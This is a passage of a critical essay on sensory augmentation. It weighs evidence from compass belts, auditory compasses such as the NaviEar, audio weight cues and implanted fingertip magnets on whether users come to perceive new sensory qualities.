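
- **Weak integration:** she finds the signal useful but may have to think about it.
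- **Sub-cognitive integration:** she uses it at least partly without attention, as a fluent reader takes in the meaning of a word.
- **Strong integration:** she can't help using it, even when it conflicts with her other senses. A ventriloquist's audience hears the voice coming from the dummy in the same way.
- **New modality:** mastering the signal takes her beyond touch and may bring a new quality of sensory perception.

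Nagel and colleagues added that a new quality might be difficult to explain to people who had never experienced it. That is probably true, but it makes the last hypothesis hard to refute, since a wearer who can't describe a new quality might still have experienced one.

After six weeks, the wearers improved at several navigation tasks. The belt also affected how their nystagmus, a type of involuntary eye movement, adapted. This suggests the signal influenced them without their having to think about it, though an eye movement can change without the person feeling anything. Only two of the four wearers reported a change in perception, which Kärcher and colleagues describe as formerly unknown.

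Kärcher and colleagues then gave a belt to R.B., a 48-year-old telephone operator who had been completely blind for 15 years. He wore it about eight hours a day for six weeks. His pointing improved as soon as he could use the signal, so the improvement can't have depended on a sensory quality that takes weeks to develop. He already owned a speaking compass, and he could have used the belt's vibration in much the same way.

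He also got better at homing (finding the way back to the start of a path) while a second task occupied his attention. This is better evidence that he no longer had to work out what the buzz meant, although practice at homing may have helped too. He found the belt useful for correcting his mental maps of familiar places, and he felt safer exploring new ones. Kärcher and colleagues consider this feeling of security the most important result.

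R.B. understood compass directions very well before he started. An earlier participant, blind from birth, could use the belt only after the experimenters explained at length what the directions were and what they meant. Deroy and Auvray's comparison with reading fits this case, because the participant had to understand what the code stood for before the signal helped.

Later work with blind wearers has also focused on practical benefits. In *Impact of a Vibrotactile Belt on Emotionally Challenging Everyday Situations* (2021), eleven blind people who used a belt for seven weeks reported less discomfort and more confidence. People can gain both from a reliable compass regardless of what it feels like to use.

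### Nine wearers and five controls

The most detailed evidence about experience comes from a seven-week study with two main publications. *The experience of new sensorimotor contingencies by sensory augmentation* (Kaspar, König and colleagues, 2014) analyses what the participants said. The other, by König and colleagues, adds sleep recordings, brain scans, a homing test and a statistical analysis of the questionnaires.

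The new belt had thirty vibrating elements. They responded within 10 milliseconds, whereas the old motors took about 200, so the buzz moved around the waist almost as fast as the wearer turned. The team also built a version without magnetic parts, which produced exactly the same vibration and could be used inside a brain scanner.

Nine people aged 19 to 32 wore the belt during all their waking hours, while five controls aged 21 to 25 had no belt. All were healthy, highly motivated, and already spent a lot of time hiking or cycling. The team also selected people who were good at observing and describing their own experience.

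Both groups spent an average of just over an hour and a half a day navigating outdoors. Every week they had a supervised session, with exercises that ranged from turning through set angles to a treasure hunt. They also filled in daily and weekly questionnaires and gave weekly interviews. The experimenters asked everyone to pay attention to how they perceived space. In addition, they asked the wearers to explore the belt's signal and the controls to observe how they found their way.

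The controls therefore make it possible to account for the effects of outdoor exercise and weeks of self-observation, but not for those of wearing a vibrating device all day or expecting it to have an effect.

### Did the wearers master the signal?

König and colleagues looked for three kinds of evidence that the wearers had mastered the rule linking their turns to the belt's vibration, in addition to the participants' reports.

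The researchers tested homing in a large hall. An experimenter led each participant, blindfolded and wearing earplugs, along a winding path and then let go. The participant tried to walk straight back to the start, four metres away, while remembering four numbers. Both groups did this with the belt on and off, before and after the seven weeks. At first, both groups did worse with the belt on. After training, the wearers did better with it on, but no effect in this test was statistically significant.

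König and colleagues suggest that the paths were too short. Each was about twenty metres long and took less than a minute, and the balance organs in the inner ear are still reliable over such distances. This makes sense, because a compass can't correct many errors if few have built up. Nagel's team had also found an improvement on simpler paths. Still, König and colleagues had predicted that the belt would help on these.

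The sleep results are mixed too. The team predicted that learning to use the belt would be procedural, like learning to ride a bicycle. Earlier research had linked such learning to more REM sleep and stronger sigma activity, a brain rhythm of 12 to 16 cycles a second. Eight wearers and the five controls slept in the laboratory once before training, on the first and fourth nights of training, and once in the last week. The wearers had more REM sleep on the first night of training (p = 0.037 on a one-sided test), but their sigma activity fell. König and colleagues then interpreted this as a sign of increased sensorimotor processing, because another team had seen a similar change in a nearby frequency band after people used a substitution device.

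People often sleep badly on their first night in a laboratory. The team gave everyone a practice nap to reduce this effect, but the night before training was still their first full night there, so some of the later increase in REM sleep may have come from getting used to the laboratory. The controls had no significant increase, but a moderate one would be easy to miss in a group of five.

During the brain scans, participants watched moving dots that simulated travel along two sides of a triangle, then used a joystick to point back to their starting point. In half the trials, the belt indicated a virtual north. After seven weeks of training, activity was lower in two areas involved in planning movement. An area that processes touch was more active with the belt on than off before training, but not significantly so afterwards. König and colleagues think the lower activity may mean the brain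 was handling the task more efficiently.

To credit the belt with these changes, the researchers would need to show that the wearers' brains changed more than the controls'. They found no significant interaction between group and date, so both groups may have changed because they had done the task before. For the touch area, the researchers would also need to show that the effect of switching the belt on changed more in the wearers than in the controls, but they don't report that comparison. The right hippocampus, which is important for navigation, was more active in the controls on average over both scans, but that doesn't show that the training caused the difference.

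*Improved Spatial Knowledge Acquisition through Sensory Augmentation* (2023) provides much better evidence that people can learn from the belt. After six weeks of training in everyday life, 27 wearers explored a virtual city in five half-hour sessions, with the belt indicating the city's north. A control group of 26 explored the same city with neither the belt nor the training. The wearers kept the belt on for three of the four tests:

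| Test | Difference between the groups' median scores |
|---|---|
| Pointing north, belt switched off | Wearers' error about 80 degrees smaller |
| Pointing to buildings | Wearers' error about 10 degrees smaller |
| Putting buildings back in place | Wearers closer by about 8 degrees in direction, 28 degrees in the way the building faced, and 22 metres in distance |
| Finding a route | Wearers about 44 seconds faster |

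The 80 degrees are less impressive than they look, because nobody had told the controls where north was. The team included the controls to check that nothing in the city revealed the direction. The wearers' accuracy is still informative, since they could find north without feeling any signal. A reviewer pointed out in the published peer-review record that the wearers might have remembered where north lay relative to landmarks. They would have learned this through the belt, but would not have needed a lasting feeling of north.

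The other differences were small compared with how much people varied, and some participants performed at around chance. The statistical tests also treated repeated trials by the same people as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The pointing comparison counted nearly 6,000 trials from only 53 people.

The team recruited the two groups through separate calls rather than assigning people at random. The groups gave similar answers about their navigation strategies beforehand, but only the belt group then spent six weeks practising. The reviewer wanted both groups to wear belts and train in the same way, with only one group getting directional information. The team replied that training with the belt and then exploring with it had been enough to produce the benefit, and accepted that they had not shown which parts were necessary.

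So people can probably learn to use the belt well enough to know a city better. But the people tested were not the nine who gave the detailed interviews, so the results can't show whether those who reported the largest changes had also learned the most.

*Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms*, a 2026 review, describes nine wearers who trained for up to 15 months, developed a stable "sense of north" and improved significantly at navigation. König and colleagues also had nine wearers, but theirs trained for seven weeks and did not improve significantly at homing. Unless the review refers to a different group, it misreports König and colleagues' study and shouldn't count as further evidence.

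### How space changed for the wearers

Eight of the nine wearers in the seven-week study said they had developed a new sense of spatial perception, and none of the five controls did. A split this lopsided would occur by chance about three times in a thousand. But participants were answering the experimenters' yes-or-no question about whether a new sense of space perception had developed, and someone who had simply become much better at keeping her bearings could reasonably have said yes.

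The wearers' descriptions are more informative. König's team summarises Kaspar and colleagues as reporting that wearers became more aware of where they were relative to other things, and of where those things were relative to one another, but did not come to perceive the magnetic field. An object's alignment with the compass directions came to seem like one of its features. Many wearers also said their mental maps had grown.

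In the first week, one wearer said that each place now carried an extra piece of information, but that they couldn't yet connect these pieces into a whole. By week six, another felt that space was "getting wider and deeper", because objects and landmarks out of sight had become present too. A third described direction as always available, and said it didn't depend on what they saw or on their mental map.

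The second of these reports could be about imagery. A person who always knows where the cathedral is may picture it behind the buildings in front of her, and space would then seem to extend further. The third is harder to explain as imagery, because the wearer distinguished direction from both sight and the map. It may describe direct awareness of a property that people normally have to work out. But the wearer called it "information" and didn't describe how it felt, so it isn't clear evidence of a new basic quality.

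One of the controls said that it was possible, with a lot of concentration, to bring compass directions into the perception of space, but that nothing changed without deliberate effort. Wearers told Kaspar and colleagues that the belt made navigation more intuitive and less effortful. This suggests that one difference between the groups was effort, but something can become effortless without acquiring a new feel. A child who has learned her times tables no longer has to add up six sevens, but the number forty-two doesn't feel any different to her. Wearers also reported a strong feeling of security and of never getting lost, but this is a familiar emotion.

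Expectation could account for some of the reports. feelSpace's *Cooperation and Research* describes the original project's aim as finding out whether humans can learn a new sense. Someone who agrees to wear a vibrating belt for seven weeks and talk about it every week has good reason to look for changes and may not want to report that nothing happened. The controls had much less reason to expect anything new.

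Expectation seems to explain how readily the wearers answered yes better than it explains everything they described. A wearer who was only saying what she thought the experimenters wanted to hear might have claimed to feel magnetism, but the wearers repeatedly gave a more modest and detailed account.

Participants who are good at describing experience can notice details that others miss, but they may also be better at finding interesting words for a small change. An average person might say only that the belt buzzes. The founders of the company that now sells the belt took part in the research, which is a good reason for independent laboratories to repeat the study, though not a reason to disbelieve the wearers.

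König and colleagues suggest adding a group that trains passively. Another useful comparison would be a deceptive belt whose "north" drifted slowly, by perhaps twenty degrees an hour. When the wearer turned, the buzz would still move around her waist in the opposite direction by nearly the right angle, but over a day it would be useless for relating one part of town to another. If her sense of space changed as much as other wearers' did, the change could not be due to learning where things were. It might be due to her expectations or to the rule linking turns to the buzz. A third group could wear belts that buzzed at random, to show how much effect expectation has when there is no rule to learn.

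Better interviews would help too. *Towards Human Sensory Augmentation* (2024) recommends micro-phenomenology, an interview method for studying how an experience unfolds. In its initial data from a task with sights and sounds that indicated depth, participants often noticed the familiar cue and the new one separately at first, and after training some experienced them together. An interviewer could find out in the same way whether a belt wearer feels a buzz and then knows which way the street runs, or simply finds that the street runs north. (This would still depend on her ability to describe her experience.)

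### "Vibration" and "something different"

Kaspar and colleagues write in their abstract that the vibration changed into a kind of spatial information over time. This could mean that wearers stopped feeling the buzz, or that they still felt it but interpreted it as information about space.

Two statements in the weekly questionnaire seem designed to settle this. Wearers rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with the statement "I perceive the transmitted information as vibration" and with another saying that they perceived it not as vibration "but as something different." One would expect someone who strongly agreed with the first to disagree with the second.

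König and colleagues ran a factor analysis on the wearers' answers to thirteen such statements, to find groups of statements whose answers rise and fall together. Each statement gets a "loading" on each group, or factor, usually between -1 and 1. Two opposite statements would normally have loadings with opposite signs, but "as vibration" had a loading of 0.87 and "not as vibration" had 0.91 on the same factor, which the team named *tactile belt perception*. Multiplying the two statements' loadings on each of the four factors and adding the results gives an implied correlation of about 0.67. Taken at face value, this means that wearers who agreed more that they felt vibration also tended to agree more that they didn't.

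The wearers may have taken "the transmitted information" to mean either the vibration itself or the direction it indicated. A wearer could feel the vibration clearly and still think of the information as a direction. In week two, one wearer described the signal as a pointer towards north or towards places such as the university or a desk at home. In week four, another described the vibration as information about north. This would be distal attribution, even though the wearers still felt the vibration.

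The team may also have reversed one of the scores before the analysis, as researchers often do with negatively worded questions, but printed the original wording in the table. The two loadings would then make sense, but the factor's meaning would depend on which statement the team reversed. Scores on this factor rose faster than on any other, by 0.24 points a week, or nearly a point and a half between the first week and the seventh. This rise would mean that wearers increasingly felt something different if the team reversed "as vibration", but that they increasingly felt vibration if it reversed the other statement.

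A third statement on the same factor, about still feeling vibration after taking the belt off (loading 0.83), doesn't decide between these readings. A lingering buzz is a familiar tactile quality, but someone could feel one in the evening and still experience the signal differently during the day.

The positive correlation might also come from combining answers from different people. Suppose Anna rates "as vibration" 5 and "not as vibration" 4 in the first week, then 4 and 5 in the last. Ben rates them 2 and 1 in the first week, then 1 and 2 in the last. Both have moved from vibration towards something different, and each person's two ratings have moved in opposite directions. But Anna tends to agree with statements and Ben doesn't, so the correlation across all four pairs of ratings is 0.8.

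With nine people, one or two such differences in how they use the scale could determine the result. If the team used one set of answers per person, they had fewer people than questions, and removing one person could change the loadings a great deal. If they used every weekly questionnaire, they had up to 63 sets, but all from the same nine people, so the analysis would mix differences between people with changes over time, as in the example. The two loadings are therefore poor evidence either that wearers felt vibration and something else at once or that the vibration turned into a new quality. Each wearer's weekly answers to the two statements would be much more useful than the factor analysis.

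### Whether wearers noticed the belt less

The scoring causes a similar problem with another factor, *conscious belt perception*. Its two main statements were "I consciously concentrate on the belt to use its information" and "I am always consciously aware of the belt while wearing it." Scores rose by 0.16 points a week, or about one point over the study. If the scores are read as printed, wearers paid increasing conscious attention to the belt.

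That contradicts what some of them said in the interviews. In week six, one wearer noticed again that they were using the signal without being aware of it. The explanation seems to be in the paper's discussion section, where König and colleagues mention in brackets that they inverted the scale for conscious belt perception. Higher scores then mean *less* conscious attention, which agrees with the interviews. They don't mention the inversion in the results section, and the table gives the statements in their original form, so they may also have inverted the scale for one of the vibration statements without marking it there.

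Wearers who notice the belt less may still be able to feel it. In week five, another wearer said that they no longer used the signal consciously all the time, even outside familiar areas, but did "use and feel the signal consciously when I need it", for example to get their bearings. This wearer could evidently bring the signal back to attention. It is unclear from the published remark whether it still felt like a buzz.

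## Auditory compasses and behavioural tests for a new quality

The belt wearers' reports can be disputed in the same way as the early reports from Bach-y-Rita's chair. Froese and Spiers call the argument over the chair an "interpretational stalemate", because supporters and critics can read the published remarks in their own favour. They propose that researchers train with the devices themselves, but this would only produce better reports. Other researchers have looked for effects that a person could not produce, or could not prevent, if she were only working out what a signal meant.

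When the train on the next track pulls forward, a passenger in a stationary train often feels that she is rolling backwards, even if she knows she isn't. Similarly, if north became part of how someone perceives space, a false north signal from an auditory compass should push her off course even when she tries to ignore it. It might also change how she perceives her own movements after she takes the device off.

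### North as a distant waterfall

Schumann and O'Regan (2017), in *Sensory augmentation*, describe headphones with a built-in compass. A connected phone played a recording of a waterfall that seemed to come from magnetic north. Software filtered the sound for each ear roughly as a listener's head, shoulders and outer ears would filter a real sound from that direction. When the listener turned her head right, the sound moved left by the same angle relative to her head, as the sound of a real waterfall would.

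Schumann and O'Regan made the sound of the waterfall move by the wrong amount as participants turned on a motorised chair, blindfolded in a dark room. In one group, the sound moved half as far as the chair turned, so a half turn sounded like a quarter turn. In the other group, it moved twice as far, so after a half turn the waterfall was in front again. Only two participants said the sound moved around them. Most heard a waterfall that stayed in place while they turned.

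Before and after this training, which lasted up to 45 minutes, the chair turned participants through various angles while they heard only white noise, and they set a pointer to show how far they thought they had turned. Training shifted these judgements in opposite directions in the two groups. In Schumann and O'Regan's linear fits to the data, participants who had heard the smaller rotations judged a half turn to be about 163 degrees before training and 132 degrees afterwards. In the other group, the judgement rose from about 210 to 250 degrees.

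In a second experiment, the chair's speed varied so that the fifteen participants couldn't estimate the angle by counting seconds. Similar shifts appeared after only 25 minutes of training. Most of the shift remained when the participants returned for another session, typically five days later.

Schumann and O'Regan argue that participants can't have been consciously interpreting the waterfall sound, because it was off during the test, and that their perception of space must therefore have changed. The first point is right, but the second doesn't quite follow. Someone who has spent 45 minutes learning that a certain amount of spinning counts as a quarter turn may go on judging it to be a quarter turn when the sound stops, even if the spinning feels the same as it did before.

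Even if the feeling did change, it was a feeling of turning, which participants had known all their lives. Schumann and O'Regan don't report that anyone described a new quality. Any simulated sound that participants took to be fixed in the world should have had the same effect, whether or not it seemed to come from the north.

Schumann and O'Regan think the signal worked so quickly because it imitated a natural sound. Adults already know how a distant sound changes as they turn their heads, so they only had to learn that this one always came from the north. The belt lacks this advantage because its buzzing doesn't resemble anything people normally feel on their waists. Schumann and O'Regan also think their result counts against an extreme form of the metamodal view, on which the brain needs only the right spatial information, however it is encoded. But they didn't train a comparison group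 on an arbitrary code, so the evidence is indirect.

If Schumann and O'Regan are right about imitation, people will probably absorb a signal faster when it closely resembles something they can already hear, but there is also less reason to expect such a signal to feel new. Their participants heard north as a waterfall in the distance, which is distal attribution with a familiar auditory quality.

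### The NaviEar

Schumann and O'Regan also worked on a later compass, the NaviEar, which people could wear outdoors. Witzel, Lübbert and colleagues based its signal on the way sailors listen for the wind (*Can perception be extended to a "feel of north"?*, 2022). When the wearer faces north, she hears a bubbling sound at full volume in both ears. As she turns towards the east, the sound fades to silence in her right ear but stays at full volume in her left ear, which now points north. By the time she faces south, she hears nothing in either ear.

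Ten people, including Witzel, trained with the NaviEar for about five days. Most completed at least eight sessions of 45 to 60 minutes, many of them while walking around Paris. They turned their heads to face a named direction, named the direction a sound indicated, and sketched the next street junction on their route. They became faster at all four scored tasks and more accurate at three of them.

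That showed they had acquired a skill, but they might still have been translating bubbles into compass directions. Witzel and colleagues therefore tested for automaticity. They argue that perception is highly automatic, since nobody has to work out that a voice is coming from the left. On this argument, a person who still has to work out where north is doesn't have a perceptual feel of it. They call automaticity necessary for such a feel but not sufficient, because people also do things automatically without perceiving anything new.

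The first test moved the source of the "wind" from north to east or west. Someone who responds automatically should struggle with this, like a touch typist using an unfamiliar keyboard layout. After training, participants took longer to name directions with the altered signal than with the normal one, but their errors were not significantly larger. When they had to turn towards a direction instead of naming it, they were not significantly slower or less accurate.

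In the second test, participants walked along 24 short paths. On 16 of these, the signal changed too slowly and then too quickly, or the reverse, and participants had to say whether they had noticed a distortion. They answered correctly 55 per cent of the time before training and 62 per cent afterwards. Witzel and colleagues compare these scores with a chance level of 50 per cent. But if the scores give each path equal weight, a participant who always reported a distortion would have scored 67 per cent, so the small improvement might mean only that people said "yes" more often.

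The third test used the fact that people can't walk straight for long without seeing where they are going. Participants wore blindfolds and earplugs and took eighteen half-metre steps towards a target, hearing the NaviEar through the bones of the skull. They veered less with the device on than off, but this was already true before training, and the benefit did not increase afterwards. A walker who simply consulted the sound like a compass could have done as well.

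The last test most resembles the moving train. Participants, again blindfolded, walked a short route from memory, such as four steps, a right turn, four steps, another right turn and four steps. The signal sometimes changed too quickly or too slowly as they turned, and the experimenters told them to ignore it. These mismatches made no significant difference, before or after training, to where participants ended up or which way they faced. So there was no sign that the signal affected their sense of direction against their will.

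Witzel and colleagues conclude that the training did not produce the automaticity they would expect from a new perceptual feel. They would have expected participants with a real feel of north to detect about 90 per cent of distortions and to show strong interference. *Towards Human Sensory Augmentation* nevertheless cites the NaviEar as an example of a signal that can become "partly automatic", which is generous given the weak and inconsistent evidence.

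The result doesn't refute the sensorimotor theory, because its defenders can say that the participants never mastered the signal. That would be much harder to argue if people passed all four tests and still described the sound for north as ordinary bubbling.

After training, half the participants reported aftereffects. Some felt as if they could still hear the bubbles changing as they moved their heads. Others described an immediate, accurate awareness of compass directions for some minutes after taking the device off. The phantom bubbles are a familiar kind of sound, like a tune stuck in one's head. The awareness of direction is more interesting because it came without any sound. But anyone who knew where north was a minute ago can keep track of it for a while, and Witzel and colleagues don't report checking how accurate these people were. The participants also said using the device took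 much less effort after training, though they were comparing it with their memory of how it felt several days earlier.

### Does a new quality have to be automatic?

Automaticity isn't sufficient to show a new sensory quality. Reading is a learned interpretation, yet the Stroop test shows that fluent readers can't switch it off. Someone who passed every NaviEar test might likewise only be interpreting the bubbles fluently, as in Deroy and Auvray's analogy with reading.

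The claim that automaticity is necessary is less secure. Witzel and colleagues tested whether people automatically *interpreted* the sound as a direction, but a new quality could come before that interpretation. People who gained sight through surgery needed several days before they could match seen shapes to felt ones, yet nobody concludes that they saw nothing until then. A NaviEar user might similarly have a new kind of experience before she could use it to find north. Failing the tests is evidence against an automatic feel *of north*, which the team was looking for, but it doesn't rule out every new quality.

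It's also unclear that someone who perceives through a signal should be good at noticing distortions in it. Almost all of Schumann and O'Regan's participants took the waterfall to be standing still even when its sound moved at half or twice the proper rate. They adjusted their judgements of how far they had turned instead. The more completely someone absorbs a signal, the more likely she may be to adapt to its errors without noticing them. The NaviEar users, however, could see the path during the distortion test, which should have made errors easier to spot. To find out whether 90 per cent is a reasonable standard, one would have to distort a natural signal by the same amount and see how often people noticed.

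Negen, Slater and Nardini (2025), in *A new audio cue to object weight resembles a naturalistic weight cue*, did compare a new signal directly with a natural one. They treat automaticity as a set of separate features, such as being fast, efficient and hard to control, so a process can have some without the others. In their first experiment, 48 people lifted boxes after hearing a tone that indicated the weight. Half learned that a higher tone meant a heavier box, and half learned the reverse. After 32 practice lifts, participants used the tone to adjust how hard they gripped and pulled before the box left the table.

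The second experiment used the size-weight illusion. If two objects weigh the same, the smaller one feels heavier. This is a good test of automatic processing because people expect the smaller object to be lighter. The 31 participants in the main analysis judged the smaller of two 500-gram jars to be about 40 per cent heavier. If they had processed the tone in the same way, a cup with a "light" tone should have felt heavier than an identical cup with a "heavy" tone. Instead, they judged it to be about 22 per cent lighter. They may have averaged what they heard with what they felt, or switched between the two across trials.

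Such a result shows that one kind of evidence can look perceptual while another doesn't, even after similar amounts of practice. The tone guided the participants' hands within about half an hour, but the illusion was absent after about an hour. We can't infer from this what lifting the cup felt like.

More practice might change this. Negen and colleagues mention that expert echolocators, who sense the size of an object by clicking and listening to the echoes, also experience a size-weight illusion. Golfers are used to practice balls being lighter than ordinary golf balls, so when the two weigh the same, they judge the practice ball to be heavier, while non-golfers don't. So people can acquire at least some of these automatic effects through experience, though neither example involved a newly invented signal.

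Five days was probably too short for a fair test of the NaviEar. Participants had at most about ten hours of formal training, while those in the seven-week belt study wore the belt during all their waking hours. PF needed months with The vOICe before she stopped having to concentrate on its sounds, and children take years to become fluent readers. On the other hand, the NaviEar's signal is far simpler than a soundscape or a page of text, and its users' response times fell most sharply after the first session. They understood the signal almost at once, which makes it a little more surprising that it still wasn't influencing them automatically by the end of the week.

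Witzel and colleagues looked for signs that more training would have helped, without much success. They report that veering improved more in people who learned more or completed more sessions. Both correlations were positive, but the team measured learning as the change in errors, so a more negative number meant more learning. If they scored veering the same way in both analyses, one correlation supports their interpretation and the other contradicts it. A study lasting several months, with the same tests every few weeks, would be much more informative than extrapolating from ten people.

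### Combining a new signal with a familiar one

Another way to compare a new signal with a natural one is to give people both and measure how precise their judgements become. According to *Merging familiar and new senses to perceive and act in space*, a user has to learn to calibrate the new signal to the space she already perceives, give it the right weight relative to her other senses, and eventually do both without effort.

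Suppose a woman is judging the distance to a boat in fog. It looks 20 metres away, with a typical error of about 3 metres. A device that turns distance into sound indicates 25 metres, with a typical error of 4 metres. These errors are standard deviations, and we assume they are independent. The best way to combine the estimates is to weight each by its reliability, which is one divided by the square of its error. Sight gets a weight of 1/9 and sound 1/16, or 64 and 36 per cent of the total. The combined estimate is 0.64 × 20 + 0.36 × 25 = 21.8 metres, with a typical error of 2.4 metres, smaller than either error alone. If the fog thickens until her visual error is 8 metres, sight should get only 20 per cent of the weight, and the best estimate becomes 24 metres.

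She might instead switch between the signals, using sight 64 per cent of the time and sound the rest. Her answers would still average 21.8 metres, but their typical error around that average would be about 4.2 metres. Even if sight and sound gave the same distance on average, switching would produce a typical error of about 3.4 metres, worse than sight alone. So when people are more precise with both signals than with the better one alone, they must be doing more than switching.

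Adults can quickly learn to combine a new sensory signal with vision. In *Bayes-Like Integration of a New Sensory Skill with Vision* (Negen, Wen and colleagues, 2018), people learned to judge distance from an echo-like sound. After two hours of training, their judgements were more precise with the sound and a visual cue together than with the better of the two alone. When the reliability of the cues changed, they adjusted how much they relied on each, without feedback on their answers. The main results were the same with a vibration in place of the sound.

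*Towards Human Sensory Augmentation* reviews this and later work and reports that the gain in precision is often smaller than the best possible. New signals also don't necessarily fuse compulsorily with familiar ones, so people can still override the combination. Both findings suggest that new signals don't yet work like natural ones, but compulsory fusion is a demanding standard for perception. A pencil standing in a glass of water looks bent but feels straight, and a person holding it can attend to either impression.

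A larger, more recent experiment makes the early success look less general. In *Learning new perceptual skills*, Scheller, Aston and colleagues (2026) tested 78 people on judging which of two squares was farther away. Participants could use two familiar cues, the square's size and the small difference between the images in their two eyes, and a new one, the pitch of a tone. After an hour of training, they combined the two familiar cues about as well as possible. Adding the tone to the difference between the eyes' images did not improve precision on average. Most people relied more on the tone when the visual cue became less reliable, but they could have done this by switching between the cues rather than combining them.

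Thirty-one of the 63 people in this part of the analysis did become more precise with the new cue, and Scheller and colleagues conclude that some people combine such cues while others don't. That may be true, but random measurement error alone would also make some people appear to benefit, so the team repeated the test in a later session. Stable differences between people accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the benefit, and one of the two significance tests narrowly missed the usual threshold. Their model often failed to produce a usable estimate, which may have made the differences look less stable than they are. But their claim that real differences between people explain most of the variation goes well beyond this evidence.

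A quarter of the participants in the comparison of familiar cues gained nothing from having both, yet nobody would deny that they see size and depth. So failing to combine a new cue with an old one is poor evidence that a particular person isn't perceiving through the new one. Combining them doesn't establish a new quality either, because the person is estimating distance, a familiar property, and the tone that contributes to the estimate may sound the same as it did on the first day.

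Experimenters still have to ask participants how the tone sounds to them. *Towards Human Sensory Augmentation* proposes adding micro-phenomenological interviews to precision tests and brain scans. The interviewer focuses on one occasion and reconstructs the order in which the parts of the experience appeared. Initial reports that two cues merged after training suggest that training can change the experience as well as test scores, but the paper doesn't say how many people reported this.

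"Merged" could mean that someone sees the square and hears the tone at the same moment, which would be a new combination of familiar qualities. It could also mean that she no longer notices a tone and just sees the square at a certain distance, which would also be a familiar quality. An interviewer could ask whether the tone still seems high or low. Interviewing people like Scheller's participants without knowing their scores would also help show whether those who describe a merged experience are the ones who became more precise.

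## Magnets under the skin, and magnetic fields that are not felt

The belt and the NaviEar turn readings from an electronic compass into a buzz or a sound. A magnet implanted in a fingertip needs no electronics, because a magnetic field moves it directly. People who have one often say they can feel magnetic fields, and some call this a sixth sense. In a 2019 experiment, people without implants showed a change in their brain rhythms when a magnetic field as weak as the earth's rotated around them, but they reported feeling nothing.

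### How a fingertip magnet works

Body-modification artists began implanting magnets in the 1990s, according to Harrison (2014) in *Sensory Enhancement, A Pilot Perceptual Study of Subdermal Magnetic Implants*. A common implant is a disc three millimetres across and less than a millimetre thick, coated to separate the metal from the flesh. When a magnetic field pulls or twists the disc, it presses on the surrounding tissue, and the touch receptors there respond as they would to any other pressure.

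Suppose a wearer moves her finger towards a fridge magnet. Its field is static, meaning it doesn't change over time, so it pulls or pushes the implant in one direction. She feels a tug that grows as she gets closer. The field around a plugged-in transformer alternates. In Europe it reverses and returns fifty times a second, and the implant rocks back and forth at the same rate, so she feels a buzz even if she keeps her finger still.

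The implant doesn't work as a compass. The earth's field is over a hundred times weaker than a fridge magnet's, and it is so uniform across a fingertip that it twists the disc very slightly without pulling it. A hospital MRI scanner's field is far stronger. Harrison quotes a Swedish body-modification artist who went into one with two magnets in his hand. The larger magnet pulled before the scan began, and the smaller one felt as if it was spinning during the scan. He came out with a bruise. Harrison advises people to have their magnets removed before a scan.

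### What wearers can detect

Kevin Warwick's group at the University of Reading wanted to use the implant to send people messages by touch, with a coil outside the finger driving the magnet. *A novel human-machine interface using subdermal magnetic implants* (Hameed, Harrison and colleagues, 2010) reports measurements of how sensitive two participants were to the strength and frequency of the coil's field.

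Harrison then compared seven people who had implants with seven who wore similar magnets stuck to the skin. He reduced the current in the coil until each person could only just feel the magnet vibrate. At 20 cycles a second (20 Hz), the median current needed was about 43 milliamps with an implant and 82 with a stuck-on magnet. At 200 Hz, the medians were about 2 and 16. These medians include everybody, but Harrison left out four extreme readings before testing the difference between the groups, which was then significant (p = 0.012).

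Harrison thinks an implant moves more freely in soft tissue than a magnet does on the surface of the skin. The people with implants had also chosen to have them, and may have had more practice at noticing small vibrations. But when he tested two people over the three months after their operations, only one became more sensitive.

People with implants were not significantly better at telling vibrations apart by strength, frequency or duration, but with seven people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage. With a smooth vibration at 50 Hz, participants needed a change of about 22 per cent to notice a difference in frequency. American mains electricity alternates at 60 Hz, 20 per cent faster than European mains, so the average participant would probably narrowly fail to tell the two apart. Harrison says that the implant doesn't widen the range of vibrations people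 can feel or make their skin more sensitive to pressure.

An implanted magnet may still feel somewhat different from a vibration applied to the outside of the hand. Strohmeier has had a magnet in his palm since 2012, and in *Novel Input and Output opportunities using an Implanted Magnet* (Strohmeier and McIntosh, 2020), McIntosh tested him with ten frequencies from 16 to 448 Hz. They expected the vibration to feel strongest at around 250 Hz, where the skin is most sensitive, but it felt stronger at lower frequencies. Below about 100 Hz, it also felt less like vibration and more like a slow, continuous pull or push, even though the magnet was moving back and forth dozens of times a second. So a wearer can't always feel whether a field is static or alternating.

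Strohmeier and McIntosh suggest that an implanted magnet stimulates a different mixture of touch receptors, with a larger contribution from those that respond to slow flutter. This is tentative, because their study had only one participant, who was also an author. Harrison, who had two magnets implanted in his own hand, found 20 Hz a less prominent "flutter" and 200 Hz a more invasive buzz, which doesn't fit well with Strohmeier's ratings. But even if an implant produces an unusual mixture of sensations, people already know from ordinary touch what pulling, pushing and buzzing feel like.

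### What wearers say they feel

Harrison also surveyed 56 people with magnets online. Most described a tingle, a buzz or a vibration. Some compared it to a foot that has gone to sleep, and one felt heat near microwave ovens. A man in California said his car-battery charger felt "chunky" and an electric motor felt "like a warm, fast-moving wind across the skin".

Other answers described the field itself. A computer technician said microwave ovens gave off a chaotic wave, while computer fans had a "nice dome/donut shape". Another wearer said following a field around was "not unlike touching an invisible form". A third felt a tingling buzz that became "mapped to a three dimensional sense" as the finger moved.

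The same experience can be accurately described as a buzz in the finger and as a dome around a fan. The pull of a small magnet or coil on an implant weakens with roughly the fourth power of distance, so it is about a sixteenth as strong at ten centimetres as at five. A buzz that is obvious at one point can therefore vanish a few centimetres away. If the technician moves his finger around a fan and notes where the buzz starts and stops, he is using the sensation in his finger to trace a dome-shaped boundary in the field, much as he might feel the outline of a vase in the dark.

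The technician used this when a client's laptop wouldn't start. The client thought the hard drive was dead and not spinning. The technician held his hand over the machine, felt the drive turning at what seemed a normal speed, and skipped part of the usual fault-finding. A welder in Britain liked to set his equipment to pulse in time with music, so that he felt the beat inside his fingers.

These are short written answers to a question about whether people could "feel" things like microwave ovens. The survey was anonymous, so Harrison couldn't ask what anyone meant by "shape". Three in five of those who explained why they had the implant wanted to sense magnetic fields. They had let somebody cut open a finger for it, so they had good reason to be enthusiastic, but not all of them were. One wrote that they usually didn't notice magnetic fields "unless I'm looking for them", and another said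 the tingling had diminished a good deal once the finger healed.

### A sixth sense?

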